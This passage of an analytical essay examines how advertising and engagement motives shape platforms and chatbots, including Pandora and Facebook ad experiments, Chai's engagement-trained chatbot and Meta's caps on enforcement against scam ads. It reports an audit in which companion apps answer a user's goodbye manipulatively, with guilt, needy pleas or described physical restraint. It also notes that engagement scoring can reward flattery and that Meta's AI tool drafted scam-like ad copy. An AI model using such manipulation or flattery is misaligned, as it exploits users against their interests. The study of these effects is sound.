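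By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening on Pandora by 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. In the first month, 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, compared with 0.07% by the end, so a one-month test would have measured less than a third of the long-run effect. People listening for less time on the days they used Pandora accounted for 18% of the lost listening. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or stopping altogether, which would not show up in a measure of session length.

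*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took over a year, as in the earlier experiment. A company that judges a change after six months may therefore see nearly all of the new subscription income but not the full drop in use.

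Even the long-run effect gave Pandora little reason to limit ads. If it played 10% more ads an hour and people listened 0.7% less, it would still play 9.2% more ads in total. Some annoyed listeners also paid $4.99 a month for the ad-free version, which made playing more ads even more attractive.

Facebook has run an even longer experiment since 2013, keeping ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of users for as long as they have their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) found that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who did not. If the effect is proportional, halving the number of ads shown per hour would raise time spent by about 5%, and Facebook would still show 47% fewer ads in total. The risk of driving people away therefore gives Facebook, too, little reason to show fewer ads.

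In spring 2022 the researchers also asked 53,083 users in thirteen countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. Some of those who accepted received real offers. The median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study would probably have detected a true gap of more than about $3.18. So ads reduce the time people spend on Facebook without clearly reducing its value to them. The toxic-post experiment also found that time spent and value to users don't always move together.

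Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth did during the research. The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would miss anyone who had left for good because of ads. The researchers think few people did, because the typical account was more than 11 years old in both groups, with a difference of only 11 days between them.

The size of the effect at Pandora may not carry over to chatbots. Pandora's listeners have to sit through an audio ad. ChatGPT's users can ignore a link below an answer, but they can also switch to a rival more easily. The effect is more likely to be similarly slow, because people also form and break chatbot habits gradually.

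### Training a chatbot for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early account of optimising a chatbot for engagement, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used people's behaviour in past conversations to label replies automatically, then trained a second model on these labels to predict how engaging a reply would be. This model scored the chatbot's possible replies and the system rejected those with low scores, so the chatbot itself did not have to change.

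The company tested the method on groups of 10,000 new daily users. The average conversation became 70% longer in the best result, and retention rose by more than 30%. The chatbot was small even for 2023, so these gains did not require an advanced model. All the authors were promoting their own company's method, and neither figure measures whether the conversations did people any good. A scoring model of this kind will favour useful answers if those keep people talking, but it will also favour flattery or emotional pressure if those work better, much as thumbs-up ratings did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

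*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each app's reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or acting out physical restraint.

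| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's 37% figure is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%. The apps with ads include the two with the highest rates, but also Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. All five sold subscriptions or other extras, so each had a reason to keep people talking whether or not it showed ads. Six apps are too few to separate that motive from the motive to earn ad revenue. The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed these replies, since a model that has learned from romantic fiction could produce some of them without anyone intending it.

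To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with one of six messages chosen at random, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
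| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that figure applies only to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold from a very low base, so the most effective reply added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, rather than greater enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the software.

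In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. People also thought the company was more exposed to legal claims. These are only stated intentions after a brief encounter, but even a small rise in the number of people who quit could outweigh the extra time spent chatting. The 82 seconds make each conversation about 9% longer. If 5% of users normally quit each month, an increase to 5.5% would shorten the average user's stay by 9% and cancel the gain.

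People reacted worst to coercive and needy replies. The hint about one more thing kept them talking longest, so a team that tested all five tactics and tracked complaints would probably drop the reply that describes grabbing the user's arm and keep the hint. The result should also apply to Meta's characters and xAI's companions, which present themselves as friends or partners too. It applies much less to someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and closes the window without saying goodbye.

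### Converting lost time into money

The toxic-post experiment is the easiest to convert into lost revenue because it measured time spent on an ad-funded platform. By the revenue identity, 9.2% less time means 9.2% less ad revenue if ad load and price stay the same. If Meta lost that share across all its apps, it would lose $5.8 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate, or about $6.35 a year of the $69 it earns from the average daily user. If revenue instead fell by 27%, in line with the fall in ads, the loss would be $17 billion a quarter.

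These estimates are high. The extension worked only on computers, and people might spend some of the time they took away from Facebook on Instagram. Scarcer ad space would also raise prices, shrinking the $5.8 billion to about $4.1 billion under the price sensitivity assumed in the earlier Meta example. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated that the experiment itself cost Facebook and Twitter $440 across all participants.

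A manager who sees only the six-week result would conclude that hiding toxic posts is expensive. But a user's total value also depends on how long that person stays:

*Value of a user = revenue per year ÷ share of users who leave each year*

If 10% leave each year, the average user stays for ten years and brings in $690. The departure rates here are illustrative.

| Situation | Revenue per year | Share leaving each year | Value of a user |
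|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts stay | $69 | 10% | $690 |
| Loss stays as in the six-week test | $62.65 | 10% | $627 |
| Loss triples, as the effect of ads did on Pandora | $50 | 10% | $500 |
| Fewer people leave | $62.65 | 9% | $696 |
| Far fewer people leave | $62.65 | 8% | $783 |

Hiding toxic posts pays for itself if it reduces yearly departures from 10% to 9%. A company that values next year's revenue at 10% less than this year's would need departures to fall to about 8.2%. Either change is hard to detect in a short test. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 people in each group if the test runs for a year, but about 112,000 if it runs for six weeks. People who disappear for a few weeks may well come back, too.

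The experiment provides little evidence about which row of the table is right. Slightly more people in the treated group were still active at the end (91% against 87.5%), but the difference could be due to chance, and "active" meant that they still used the browser, not that they liked Facebook. Pandora's result shows that a small response can grow for a year, but not that people would keep drifting away from a feed because it had become more pleasant.

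Most safeguards on AI features would remove far less than this extension did. It hid 4.9% of what people would have seen on Facebook, so time spent there fell by about 1.9% for each 1% of material hidden. Suppose that this relationship is proportional, that abusive AI images hold attention as well as the material the extension hid, and that blocking them removes one item in 10,000 from Meta's feeds. Meta would then lose 0.02% of its users' time, worth about $12 million a quarter. At that rate, Meta would take about two centuries to lose as much as it set aside for its settlement with the states. The calculation does not apply to chatbots without ads.

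### The limit Meta put on fighting scam ads

Companies seldom write down how much revenue they are willing to give up to prevent harm, but Meta did, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article and several follow-ups.

Late in 2024 Meta estimated that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in $7 billion a year, according to a separate document. Yet in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million by Reuters' calculation. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

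The limit covered revenue lost from honest advertisers blocked by mistake as well as from fraudsters. It may also have allowed more enforcement than it seems to, because Meta can sell a blocked ad's space to another bidder. If the next-highest bidder pays 90% as much, Meta loses only 10 cents for each dollar of scam ads it removes, so a limit of $135 million would allow it to remove $1.35 billion of them. If nobody else wants the space, the same limit would allow it to remove only $135 million.

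Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents include plans to reduce the figure to 7.3% of revenue by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Meta was therefore trying to reduce the problem, but it took revenue into account when setting the pace.

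Meta was similarly cautious about banning advertisers, and did so only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the only alternative were to do nothing, this threshold would make sense only if Meta considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). But Meta could also make likely fraudsters pay more to win an auction, which reduced the number of scam ads it sold but earned it more from each one that remained. According to Stone, tests of this approach showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

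Some of the 2025 documents explicitly link a decision to revenue. In May, staff found that 800 accounts selling ads from China had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. An employee who was asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind most of them said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

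Meta also knew of a stronger measure, checking every advertiser's identity. This would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, so Meta chose to do it only where the law required it. Taiwan required it and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

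This is stronger evidence of an advertising motive than anything in the chatbot cases, because the harmful item is itself the ad. Meta loses an advertiser's payment when it blocks a scam, whereas X loses whatever attention an altered photograph might have attracted. The 0.15% therefore doesn't show how much money Meta would give up to make its chatbots safer.

In November 2025 Horwitz tested Meta's defences by buying ads that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's Advantage+ system offered ten AI-generated variants, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined them and ran his own version, which reached more than 20,000 people. A better tool for writing ads can raise Meta's revenue by making fraud more persuasive, and Meta would lose sales directly if the tool didn't write such promises.
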